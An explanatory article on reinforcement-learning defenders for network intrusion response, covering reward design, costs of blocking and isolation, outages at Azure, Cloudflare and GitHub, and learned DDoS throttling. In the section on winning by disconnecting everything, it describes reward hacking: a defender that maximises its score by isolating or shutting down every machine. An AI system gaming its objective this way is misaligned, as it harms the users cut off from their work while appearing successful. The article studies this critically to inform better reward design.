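# Reinforcement learning for network intrusion response, and the harm learned defenders can do by blocking traffic and shutting down machines

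## How a learned defender responds to an intrusion, and what its actions can break

A network intrusion begins when someone gains access to a computer they have no right to use. The intruder then usually looks for other machines, tries weak passwords or known software flaws on them, gets administrator rights, and finally copies or destroys data. Defenders need both detection, which is noticing that an intrusion may be under way, and intrusion response, which is acting on that suspicion, for instance by blocking an address, disconnecting a machine, or wiping it and reinstalling it from a clean copy.

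A mistaken response can do more harm than a mistaken alarm, because it can stop a department's work rather than waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. For a long time, research dealt mostly with alarms. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) judged that researchers had largely neglected automatic action. In the CSET edition, they count five times as many applications in detection as in response.

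Research on intrusion response has grown since then, and most of it uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. A learned defender is a software agent that has learned to choose defensive actions through this training rather than from a programmer's instructions. Researchers train and test these agents in simulators, which are simplified software models of a network, and occasionally on emulated networks, which run real operating systems and software on virtual machines.

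### The actions, from mildest to most disruptive

Much of the research uses a simulator named CybORG and the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on it with support from a research collaboration among the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the defender chose one of 145 actions at each step, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). That large number comes from applying a few kinds of action to different machines. Adding the blocking and isolation that other systems offer gives roughly this menu:

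- Monitor: sweep the network for suspicious activity, or record more detail about one machine. This interrupts nobody.
- Analyse: examine one machine closely for signs of an intruder. Users notice nothing, but the defender has spent its turn.
- Deploy a decoy: set up a fake service or file that only an intruder has reason to touch. Ordinary work carries on.
- Remove: stop a program or delete a file that looks malicious. If the suspicion is wrong, whatever depended on that program stops too.
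- Block traffic: drop messages from an address, or between two parts of the network. Legitimate users of the same route lose it as well.
- Isolate: cut one machine off from the network. Everyone who relies on its services loses them until someone reconnects it.
- Restore: wipe the machine and reinstall it from a clean copy. The machine is out of service meanwhile, and changes made since the copy may be gone.

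Removing, blocking, isolating and restoring are disruptive actions, meaning they can interrupt legitimate use. They are listed roughly from least to most disruptive, but the harm also depends on the machine. For example, isolating a payroll database for an hour does more harm than reinstalling a spare laptop.

Defenders need the harsher actions because the milder ones often fail. *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulator in which removing a malicious process works only until the intruder gains higher privileges, after which the defender has to restore the machine. Isolating a machine does not remove the intruder either. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added an isolate action to CAGE 2 and modelled it as unplugging the machine, so the attack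 can resume as soon as the defender reconnects the machine without cleaning it.

Simulators penalize these actions differently. Tholl and colleagues subtract 0.2 points for isolating a user's machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for the operational server that the attacker is after. The 2023 multi-agent study likewise scales the penalty for a restore with the importance of the machine. CAGE 2 directly penalized only one action, the restore, as *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes, and *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a flat penalty of 1 point for restoring any device in a CAGE scenario. Under a flat penalty, a defender loses as many points for wiping a laptop as for wiping a critical server. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous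 Cyber Defence*, use nearly the same pair of machines to illustrate how a scoring rule can equate situations that differ in practice.

### Reinforcement learning, followed through one defender

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on an emulated network of eight virtual machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. Scripts simulated staff browsing the web, logging in to servers, querying the database and moving files. Other scripts simulated the attacker. Each episode lasted 100 five-second steps, or about eight minutes.

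At every step the defender observes, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, whether a decoy is running on it, whether a trap has gone off, and the times of any exploit attempts or contacts with a decoy. It then isolates a machine, reboots it, raises its log detail, plants a decoy or waits. A reboot clears malicious code that lives only in memory, but it also logs out all the machine's users. Isolation took under a second and a reboot two to six seconds, and the trained defender came to prefer isolation where the two were otherwise equivalent.

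After the defender acts, it receives a reward, a single number calculated by a rule called the reward function. In this case the function subtracts points when the attacker compromises a machine, gains administrator rights or extracts data, and also when the defender isolates a machine that people are using or drops their sessions by rebooting it. Because the defender receives only the total, it can't tell from one bad score whether the attack or its own response did the damage, and has to work that out over many episodes.

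Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, so as to raise the long-run total of the rewards. Later rewards count for less. *Ask the Expert* (2026), which concerns a different learned defender, gives the standard formula for the quantity to maximise. Written out, it is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters for disruption. Suppose that isolating a web server costs 1 point now and prevents a theft that would cost 10 points five minutes later, which is 60 steps. With γ at 0.99 the theft weighs about 5.5 points today, so isolation pays. With γ at 0.9 it weighs less than 0.02 points, and the best policy lets the theft happen.

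Two training algorithms are common in this field. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the discounted total reward from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and keeps each adjustment small. Tholl and colleagues tried both in their extended simulator. Near the end of 150 practice episodes, the best PPO configuration averaged about −48 and the best DQN configuration about −108, though they note that 150 episodes may have been too few. Algorithms like these can need millions of interactions, and on a running network, every machine isolated for practice disconnects someone. Du and Kiekintveld addressed this by training a predictive model of the network and doing most of the policy training inside that model.

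The defender's main difficulty is that it cannot directly observe whether a machine is compromised. In the intrusion that Du and Kiekintveld trace, the attacker enters a public web server through a flaw in a WordPress plugin, which raises a single alert that looks like the ones for every other malformed request that morning. The attacker then scans the private machines, guesses a weak password on the time server, gains full control of it and reaches the database. Meanwhile, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan indistinguishable from the attacker's, a backup job logs in to the same time server, and the internal web server sends legitimate queries to the database during the theft. Isolating the public web server early would have stopped the attack, but it would also have disconnected the server's active users.

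In reinforcement learning, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hicks and colleagues define it by a set of hidden states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards, a discount factor, a set of possible observations, and a model giving the probability of each observation. An attack and a backup job can produce the same observation, so the defender has to act on probabilities and on information it retains from earlier steps.

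Simulators often make this easier than it is in practice. The 2024 study with the fixed penalty for restoring a machine represents the whole network in 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. The bits record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the machine and what level of access it has, which can be "unknown". Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, warn against observations that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of compromised machines. A defender trained on such a list gets no practice at judging whether an alarm is real.

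Against a cautious attacker who probed and withdrew, FOE-Dreamer sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while it was still unsure what type of attacker it faced, and users lost their sessions unnecessarily. Du and Kiekintveld did not count how often this happened. On average, the defender lost 48 points per episode against the cautious attacker, compared with 178 for a defender that never acted. Those totals combine attack damage and user disruption, so they don't show how much legitimate work the defender sacrificed for its better score.

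### Winning by disconnecting everything

Training improves whatever the reward function measures, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score without doing the job its designer intended. The CSET edition of the 2023 report gives the example of an agent that is meant to keep malware off every system and may do so by turning all the systems off.

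In a hypothetical network of eight machines, the reward function subtracts 1 point per step for each compromised machine and nothing else. A defender that isolates all eight in the opening steps scores close to zero, the best possible result, but nobody in the organisation can work. If the designer also subtracts 0.1 points per step for each isolated machine, isolating all eight loses 0.8 points per step, which is still less than the 1 point lost for a single compromised machine. A defender that cannot locate the intruder therefore scores better by isolating every machine.

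The penalty for disruption must be high enough, and it must also reflect the disruption that actually occurs. Hicks and colleagues note that, without simulated users, a defender may learn to defeat the attacker while badly disrupting normal traffic. Simulated users, which the papers call green agents, are scripted agents that do ordinary work and that the defender can obstruct. Including them in the simulator lets a designer penalize the defender for work that fails as well as for the actions it takes.

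If the penalty for each intervention is high, an agent may learn to do nothing. *Ask the Expert* describes crude agents that either hesitate while the attacker moves between machines or blindly disrupt critical services.

### When a block is worth its cost

For a single decision, the right trade-off is a short calculation. Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, studied detection systems that try to minimise cost, and the part of that work headed *Cost Factors and Metrics* separates damage cost, the harm an attack does when detection is absent or ineffective, from response cost, the cost of acting on an alarm. A blocking rule follows from weighing one against the other. Let p be the chance that the target is malicious, e the share of the damage that a block would prevent, D the damage and C the cost of blocking. Block when

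p × e × D > C

The left side is the average damage the block prevents. C applies to every block, including correct ones, because cutting off a compromised server also cuts off its legitimate users.

People most easily misjudge p, the probability that an alarm comes from a real attack. Take 10,000 connections, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate connections. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate connections, so p is only about 9%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued from this effect that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes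 the detector useless.

Suppose each attack does 100 points of damage and a block prevents all of it, so D is 100 and e is 1. The left side of the rule is then about 9. If each block does 5 points of harm, the defender should respond to every alarm with a block. The blocks do 549 points of harm in total, and the occasional missed attack adds 10. If each block actually does 20 points of harm, the same policy is worse than no defence at all.

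| Policy | Total cost if a block costs 5 | Total cost if a block costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Block every alarm | about 559 | about 2,206 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the designer set C to 5 in the reward function when the true figure was 20. Training would push the defender towards blocking every alarm, and the training score would not reveal the mistake, because it also uses 5. The score would show a total loss of 559, well below the loss from doing nothing, but in the organisation the policy would do more than twice as much harm as the attacks it prevents. The break-even value of C in this example is about 9, so the defender would do more harm than good even if the true figure were only twice the designer's. Better detection could make blocking worthwhile at a true C of 20, but p would have to exceed 20%. This detector would reach that level by cutting its false alarms from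 1% of legitimate connections to about 0.4%.

Every reward function that assigns values to actions contains thresholds like these, even if no one has calculated them. Hicks and colleagues give typical values of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. If the −2 applies only once and a restore would prevent it, restoring is worthwhile only when the chance of compromise is above 55%, because the defender loses 1 point and forgoes 0.1 to avoid losing 2. If the −2 recurs at every step, the threshold is much lower. Reinforcement learning is useful because real decisions affect later ones in this way. A block now changes what the attacker does next, what the defender can observe and the penalties for later actions.

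### How far deployment has gone

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audit the fourth CAGE benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They know of no defender in production whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning. They add that an agent can't practise on real break-ins in a working network, so nearly all the support for the idea comes from simulations and small emulated networks.

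That is the same position as a few years earlier, though research has advanced a good deal. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023. Tholl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents trained in CybORG were not in operational use either. They attributed this mainly to the mismatch between a simulator's fixed rules and a real network, where neither attacker nor defender is limited to a short list of actions. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised a joint effort on AI and cybersecurity in 2024. It gives fully autonomous defence as the goal of this line of research but describes the work so far as demonstrating concepts. Policies can fail even when moved from a simulator to an emulated network. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early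 CybORG test in which policies trained in simulation succeeded 66% of the time on the matching emulated network, and they leave the transfer of their own defender to a production network for future work.

Automatic response without reinforcement learning is already routine. Rice and colleagues describe playbooks, which are fixed instructions for isolating or reinstalling a machine without human involvement when a known attack pattern appears. Microsoft sells a more elaborate system called automatic attack disruption, which can block all communication with a suspicious device, disable a user's account and, in a preview version, isolate a compromised device for a limited time. Microsoft lists several kinds of machine learning that it uses to improve detection and make these actions more precise, including neural networks and small language models, but not reinforcement learning.

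Microsoft keeps disruption low by requiring a high p. Its detectors must be right in at least 99% of the cases where they would trigger containment, measured on production data. The detector in the worked example caught 99% of attacks, but only 9% of its alarms were right. To meet Microsoft's standard while still catching 99% of attacks, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 legitimate connections. Microsoft also runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, lets customers exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, and lets security staff undo any automatic action. A high p alone does not justify automatic action where C is enormous, as it is for a service on which thousands of others depend. Automatic defences caused outages at Microsoft's own Azure cloud in 2024 and at Cloudflare in 2025.

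## When automatic defences caused the outage: Azure in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Nobody has reported that any of the systems in this section was a learned defender. They followed rules written by engineers, and at Cloudflare engineers made the damaging change. The incidents are still useful because they happened on live networks with customers, not in simulators. Most of the accounts come from the companies responsible, which had the logs but also a reason to protect their reputations.

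A defensive measure can go wrong in several ways, and one incident may involve more than one of them:

- Wrong decision: the defence acts against something legitimate, or acts when the harm of acting is greater than the benefit.
- Right decision, badly carried out: the response is worth making, but the network doesn't do what the defence intended.
- Change spread too widely too fast: a fault that could have inconvenienced a few users reaches everyone before anyone notices it.

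### Azure, 30 July 2024

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. Customers reach many of its services through Azure Front Door, which handles web traffic at nearly 200 locations worldwide. On 30 July 2024, attackers flooded several of these locations with requests to open connections. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send traffic at once to leave no capacity for real users.

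Microsoft first described the cause only as an unexpected spike in usage. It later said, in a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), that a DDoS attack had triggered the outage and that an error in its defences seemed to have amplified the attack instead of reducing it. Its preliminary review, published a few days later, gives a different sequence. According to the full text in Boltrics' *Azure Accessibility Issues* (2024), the attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and the protection service dealt with it automatically, with little effect on customers. The outage began at 11:45, an hour after the attack had ended.

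At that point the protection service was returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power cut had disabled the service's controls at one European site, so the routes there didn't change and European traffic kept passing through the protection equipment. Microsoft says this alone would have harmed nobody. But an older, unnoticed configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe to the same equipment. The extra load caused congestion, and customers in several regions had slow or failed connections.

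Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem within two minutes, but the repair took much longer. A more detailed Microsoft timeline, preserved in ghoul-ssz's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), shows that engineers confirmed the congestion at 12:55 and ended most of the disruption by 13:58, after rerouting traffic. At 16:15 they found a device in Europe that was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. They tried to resend the command but couldn't reach the device, so they removed it from the network, which took until 19:32. Service returned to normal at 19:43, almost eight hours after the outage began. The first repair also had side effects. The Stack reported that Microsoft tried a revised version in Asia Pacific and Europe and checked the results before applying it in the Americas.

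Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024) lists the Azure portal, Azure App Services and some Microsoft 365 administration tools among the services that failed, while Teams, Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and OneDrive kept working. SecurityWeek cites a BBC report that water utilities, courts and banks were among the organisations that had trouble.

Azure was right to divert the flood but did so badly. The attack lasted 30 minutes and customers barely noticed it, whereas the main phase of the outage lasted two hours and 13 minutes. Azure may still have been better off with the protection, because Microsoft's review contains no estimate of what the flood would have done to an undefended network. But the outage shows that ending a defensive action can be as risky as starting one. Microsoft has since added the missing configuration, so that a fault in the protection for one area can't spread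 to others. It also planned better monitoring for protection equipment that still carries traffic but no longer responds to its controls.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare passes requests between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In the first week of December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, which is widely used web software. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible, according to TechInformed (2025).

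Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory to check it, and at the time it held at most 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, accepts 1 megabyte by default. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers began raising the firewall's limit to match, to protect as many customers as possible. They released this change gradually, and during the release they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

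The tool worked through a firewall rule whose only action was to run another set of rules. To disable the tool, the engineers followed the standard procedure and turned off the rule with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling misbehaving rules. But nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of this type. The software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, found none and crashed. The bug had been in the code for many years.

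From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, nearly every request failed with an error on websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its managed set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves. The newer version of the proxy, written in a language with stricter checks, handled the same change without trouble.

Cloudflare was right to protect its customers, and switching off a tool it didn't need was reasonable. But switching off the tool triggered a bug, and the outage was large because that change reached every server in seconds. The change protected nobody and could have waited, yet Cloudflare released it instantly while releasing the urgent protection gradually.

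Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes does about as much harm as losing all of it for seven minutes. If the change had first gone to a random 1% of servers, and engineers had reversed it just as quickly, the harm would have equalled about four seconds of complete failure. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the errors began. A smaller failure might have taken longer to trigger the alerts, but even several hours with the change on 1% of servers would have done less harm than the actual outage.

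Cloudflare already knew about this weakness, because a longer outage on 18 November had also begun with a security change that reached the whole network at once. The company had promised customers safeguards against a repeat, but hadn't finished installing them by 5 December.

### Wrong decisions in 2026: Microsoft Defender and GitHub

On 30 April 2026 Microsoft released an update to Defender, its security software for Windows, that wrongly identified two root certificates from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, as a Trojan. A root certificate is a file that Windows uses as a starting point when it checks whether a website or program is genuine. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026) reports that Microsoft added the detection after learning of compromised certificates. The root certificates themselves were sound, and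 Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, a statement on DigiCert's website, attributes the mistake to Microsoft's detection logic.

On machines where Defender quarantined the certificates, any program or connection that relied on them failed its checks. Notebookcheck reported that some administrators spent hours looking for the cause, while others saw the Trojan warning and reinstalled the operating system. A corrected update automatically restored the certificates but couldn't undo the reinstallations.

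GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing software code, had a smaller problem that lasted longer. Logged-out visitors got "Too many requests" errors during ordinary browsing. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose*, published in January 2026, traces the errors to rules the company had added in emergencies during past abuse and never removed. The rules combined technical fingerprints of a request with patterns specific to GitHub. Of the requests that matched a fingerprint, GitHub blocked the 0.5% to 0.9% that also matched the other patterns. The wrongly blocked requests made up about three or four in every 100,000 across the site, too few to notice in overall traffic figures. GitHub found the problem through users' public complaints.

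### What a better reward function could have prevented

A reward function would probably have prevented neither the Azure outage nor the Cloudflare one, because it affects which action an agent chooses but not whether the network carries that action out. If a learned defender trained with a perfectly accurate penalty for disruption had controlled Azure's flood protection, it would presumably have done what the existing system did: divert the flood and hand the traffic back afterwards. Training could have prepared it for the failed handover only if the simulator included commands that don't take effect. At Cloudflare, no designer could have set a penalty for triggering a bug that nobody knew about.

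Defender's mistake was its choice of target, but a more accurate penalty for disruption might not have prevented it. Under the blocking rule from the previous section, the penalty for removing a root certificate would be very high, because so many programs rely on it. However, the detection logic matched these certificates, so a defender relying on it would have given them a probability near 1 of being malicious. Because a compromised root certificate is also extremely dangerous, the rule might still have favoured removal. A list of objects that Defender may never remove without human approval would have protected the certificates, whatever the detector reported.

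A better reward function could have helped more at GitHub. During an attack, most requests that match a blocking rule may come from abusers, which justifies the rule. Once the abusers change their methods, a larger share of the matches come from legitimate visitors, and the rule starts to do more harm than good. If a defender's reward included a penalty for each failed visit, its score would fall as this happened. But the defender would change its behaviour only if it kept learning after deployment, because a policy that has finished training is as fixed as GitHub's old rules were.

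Reinforcement learning is better suited to cases in which a response makes the original problem worse, because it takes later consequences into account. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes such a case, which involved no attacker, on 29 September 2026. A routine software release in Sweden raised traffic to one internal service to about 20 times its normal level, and copies of the service could no longer open connections to their database. An automatic health check used a fixed rule that tested only whether each copy could reach the database at that moment. It treated a failed test as a fault in that copy and restarted the copy, although the database was healthy and a restart didn't reduce the traffic. While some copies restarted, the others carried more load and then failed the check too. Customers had intermittent failures for almost six hours, and service began to recover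 only when engineers changed the check. In a simulator that modelled the load realistically, an agent penalised for failed requests could have learned that these restarts were harmful.

### Staged rollout, limits on scope and quick reversal

In a staged rollout, a small group of machines receives a change first, and the rest receive it only if that group stays healthy. The rest go without the protection while they wait. To compare the harm from faults with the harm from waiting, suppose a hypothetical security update for a million machines has a 1% chance of being faulty, and count 1 point of harm for each machine it breaks. Releasing it everywhere at once causes 10,000 points of harm on average. If 10,000 machines receive it an hour before the rest, and any fault shows up within that hour, the average harm from faults drops to 100 points, but the other 990,000 machines stay unprotected for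 an extra hour. Staging is worthwhile if that hour of exposure causes less than 0.01 points of harm per waiting machine on average. The exposure could cause more harm than that if attackers are already exploiting the flaw on a large scale, and then it is better to release the update everywhere at once.

Organisations may be under increasing pressure to move quickly. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, thinks the rush to patch and harden systems against AI-powered attacks contributed to a series of outages in November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages*). This is one executive's opinion, but Cloudflare's outage fits his description.

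Staging also works only if people and software follow the stages. Azure Front Door's system for testing configuration data at a few sites before wider release initially blocked some faulty data in October 2025. Microsoft says the data then bypassed that system during a manual cleanup and spread beyond the test sites. On 30 September 2026, a temporary pause on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and many updates that should have been spread out started within a short period. Some gateways also reported themselves healthy before they had finished loading their settings. The update then moved on to the backup gateway, so some customers lost both.

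A learned defender could cause the same problem. If an organisation installed one policy on thousands of machines, a mistake in that policy could isolate many of them within seconds. Testing each new version on a few machines first would reduce this risk, as would capping how many machines the defender may isolate at once. A cap limits the damage even from mistakes nobody foresaw, but it also restricts the defender during a real attack that spreads quickly.

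A change is easiest to reverse when the defender still controls what it changed. Cloudflare took 24 minutes to start reversing its change, but the system that had quickly spread the fault then spread the correction in about a minute. Azure's engineers spent hours on a device that no longer accepted commands. In the September 2026 incident, the affected gateways automatically returned to their last working settings after about 30 minutes of failed attempts to load new ones. This is a reason for learned defenders to isolate a machine rather than restore it when either would contain the attack, since a mistaken isolation is much easier to undo.

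Defences also need a rule for what happens when they fail. Cloudflare is changing its software so that a corrupt configuration file no longer stops traffic. The firewall will return to a known good configuration or let requests through without scoring them. Letting unscored requests through keeps websites available but may admit an attack, so Cloudflare expects some services to let customers choose between passing unchecked traffic and blocking it.

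## Learning how much traffic to drop during a flooding attack

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, such as the flood that hit Azure in July 2024, the attacker doesn't need to break in. The defender therefore has nothing to clean or reinstall, and mainly decides how much traffic to drop and where. A clumsy defence does the same kind of harm as the attack by preventing legitimate requests from arriving.

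The target of a flooding attack can't filter the traffic alone, because the last link before it may already be full. Routers further away have to drop some of the traffic first. Each of those routers forwards traffic from several senders, who may include both attackers and legitimate users. Attackers can forge source addresses, so addresses are a poor way to tell the two apart. Close to the senders, each attacking machine may also send only a little ordinary-looking traffic. If a router drops 40% of the packets bound for the target at random, its legitimate users lose about 40% of theirs.

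### Uniform and selective dropping

Suppose a server can handle 10 units of traffic. Legitimate users send 6 units and attackers send 12, so 18 arrive. If every router drops the same share of its traffic, each must drop 44%, and only 3.3 of the 6 legitimate units get through, although the server could have handled all 6.

Now suppose the traffic comes through two routers. Router A carries 4 legitimate units and no hostile ones, while router B carries 2 legitimate units and all 12 hostile ones. Router A can forward everything, which leaves room for 6 of router B's 14 units. A defender that could tell individual senders apart would do even better, because it could drop 8 hostile units and no legitimate ones.

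| What the defender can control | Legitimate units delivered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One drop rate for all traffic | 3.3 of 6 | 56% |
| A separate drop rate for each router | 4.9 of 6 | 81% |
| A separate drop rate for each sender | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The averages don't show that setting a separate rate for each router leaves the legitimate users behind router B worse off. They keep 43% of their traffic, compared with 56% under the uniform rate, because they share a router with the attackers.

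### How router throttling works

*Distributed response to network intrusions using multiagent reinforcement learning* (Malialis and Kudenko, 2015) presents a method that learns a drop rate for each router. The details here come from Malialis's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Network Intrusion Response* (2014), which covers the same work. The method is old for this field, but its reward function accounts for disruption more directly than most.

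A learning agent runs on each of a set of routers several steps away from the server. Each agent observes only how much traffic bound for the server reached its router in the latest time window, which lasted two seconds in the first experiments. It then drops between 0% and 90% of that traffic, in increments of 10 percentage points. Malialis ruled out 100% because it would cut off all legitimate users whose traffic passes through that router, which is what the attacker wants.

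All the agents receive the same reward:

r = −1, if the server's load is above its limit U

r = (legitimate traffic that reached the server) ÷ (all legitimate traffic sent), otherwise

The reward includes no fixed penalty for acting. Dropping packets lowers the reward only when some of them are legitimate, and then in proportion to how much legitimate traffic is lost. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how large a penalty to assign to blocking.

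The designer still chooses the −1 punishment for an overload, and its size affects how much risk the agents take. Suppose a cautious set of drop rates always delivers 70% of legitimate traffic, and a looser set delivers 90% but sometimes overloads the server. The looser set earns more on average only if it causes an overload less than about 10.5% of the time. With a punishment of −5, that limit would fall to about 3.4%, and the agents would drop more legitimate traffic to avoid overloads.

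Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward for taking action a at traffic level s, and after every step moves the estimate a little towards the reward it received:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The usual term for future rewards is missing because Malialis set the discount factor γ to 0. Malialis argues that attackers and users come and go so unpredictably that the next state doesn't depend much on the agents' last action. This assumption fits a flood at a constant rate better than an attacker who watches the defence and adapts.

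Malialis compared the agents with two fixed algorithms, Baseline and AIMD. Baseline makes every router drop the same share of its traffic, as in the first row of the table above. AIMD sets the same maximum rate for every router, halving it when the server is overloaded and raising it in small steps when there is spare capacity. Routers with little traffic stay under the maximum and drop nothing, so AIMD protects many legitimate users without learning.

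In simulated networks with two and three agents, the learned defender clearly beat Baseline in every test. It mostly tied with AIMD, but did slightly worse in one test, where two agents faced a gradually increasing flood, and clearly better when the attackers switched their traffic on and off rapidly. AIMD has to search for a new maximum each time the flood changes, whereas a trained agent immediately applies the drop rate it has learned for the load it observes.

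### Dividing credit among a hundred routers

A shared reward works badly in a large group. If 101 routers choose well and one drops its customers' traffic for no reason, all 102 receive nearly the same good score, so the router at fault learns little from its mistake. Malialis used two remedies, which also appear in *Coordinated Team Learning and Difference Rewards for Distributed Intrusion Response*, a conference paper by Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko.

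The first was to divide the routers into teams and reward each team for the share of its own legitimate traffic that it delivered. A team may exceed its portion of the server's capacity as long as the server as a whole isn't overloaded. The second was the difference reward, which compares the result with what would have happened if one agent had dropped nothing:

Dᵢ = G − G(if agent i drops nothing)

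where G is the reward for the group. For this version, Malialis also made the punishment gradual. It is the server's load divided by 2U, with a minus sign, and it can't go below −1.

The thesis gives an example with three routers and a server limit of 8. Router A receives 2 legitimate and 5 hostile units and drops 90%. Router B receives 1 legitimate unit and drops half. Router C receives 1 legitimate and 5 hostile units and drops half. The server receives 4.2 units. Of the 4 legitimate units sent, 1.2 reach it, so G is 1.2 ÷ 4, or 0.3.

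If router A had dropped nothing, the load would have been 10.5, and the group would have received −10.5 ÷ 16, or about −0.66. Router A's difference reward is therefore 0.3 + 0.66 = 0.96, which strongly encourages it to keep dropping traffic. If router C had dropped nothing, the load would have been 7.2, still under the limit, and the group would have received 0.425. Router C's difference reward is about −0.13, as is router B's, so both learn to drop less, even though router C carries attack traffic.

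With 102 agents, these changes made a large difference. The agents learned during the attack, and the figures are averages over 500 simulated networks.

| Defender | Legitimate traffic delivered |
|---|---|
| Agents with one shared reward | 46% |
| AIMD, no learning | 76% |
| Agents with team rewards | about 81% |
| Agents with difference rewards | 88% |
| Agents with both | 90% |

The best version performed at about the same level with 1,002 agents. The 102-agent version still delivered 75% with about a quarter of the routers out of action. These larger tests ran in a simulator, a simplified model written in C++ with no real operating systems or routers, though Malialis calls it an emulator.

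### Who loses the other 10%

The thesis gives figures for each router in one example with 12 routers. The best learned defender delivered 90% of the legitimate traffic overall, compared with 70% for AIMD. But at one router, which carried 0.50 megabits per second of legitimate traffic and 9.31 of attack traffic, the learned defender dropped 90% of everything. AIMD dropped 77% there, so that router's legitimate users would have been better off with AIMD. This happens because the reward function adds up traffic and ignores how the loss is divided among users. A penalty for the worst-served router would change the result but lower the average.

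The simulated traffic also made the problem easier. Each legitimate user sent at most 1 megabit per second and each attacker between 2.5 and 6, so a heavy load was a good sign of an attack. When Malialis gave the attackers the same range as the users, the best learned defender's share fell from 90% to 69%, still 17 points above AIMD. An attacker needs many more machines to cause a flood at these lower rates. But because the agent observes only traffic volume, the same weakness would matter if a router became busy for an innocent reason, such as a popular product launch.

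Malialis also simplified how users react to losses. The simulated users keep sending at a fixed rate whatever happens, so if 10% of their packets are dropped, they lose 10% of their traffic. Most ordinary web traffic instead uses TCP, or newer protocols with similar rules, which treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. A common approximation is that TCP's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so an increase in losses from 0.1% to 10% cuts the speed to a tenth or less. A flooding machine can ignore the losses and keep sending. For TCP users, a random 10% drop rate could therefore do far more harm than the reward function in these tests would have measured.

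### Controlling individual senders

Controlling each sender separately addresses part of this, because a defender can throttle one user without dropping any traffic from a well-behaved neighbour behind the same router. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025), a survey, places the per-host throttle of Simpson, Rogers and Pezaros among the first research on learned flood defence. Their agent uses measurements of the overall load and statistics about each flow (the stream of packets between one sender and one destination) to choose the probability of dropping packets from that sender or flow.

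Malialis's agent can respond to a busy router only by dropping more traffic from everyone behind it. A per-sender agent can judge each sender by its own behaviour, including how its traffic changes after the agent throttles it. A TCP user normally slows down, while a crude flooding machine may not. This gives the agent a chance to correct a wrong decision, although the user has already lost some traffic by then. TCP users should benefit most, since even light random losses hurt them. Traffic such as constant-rate video or voice should benefit less, because it looks more like a flood and doesn't slow down when packets are lost.

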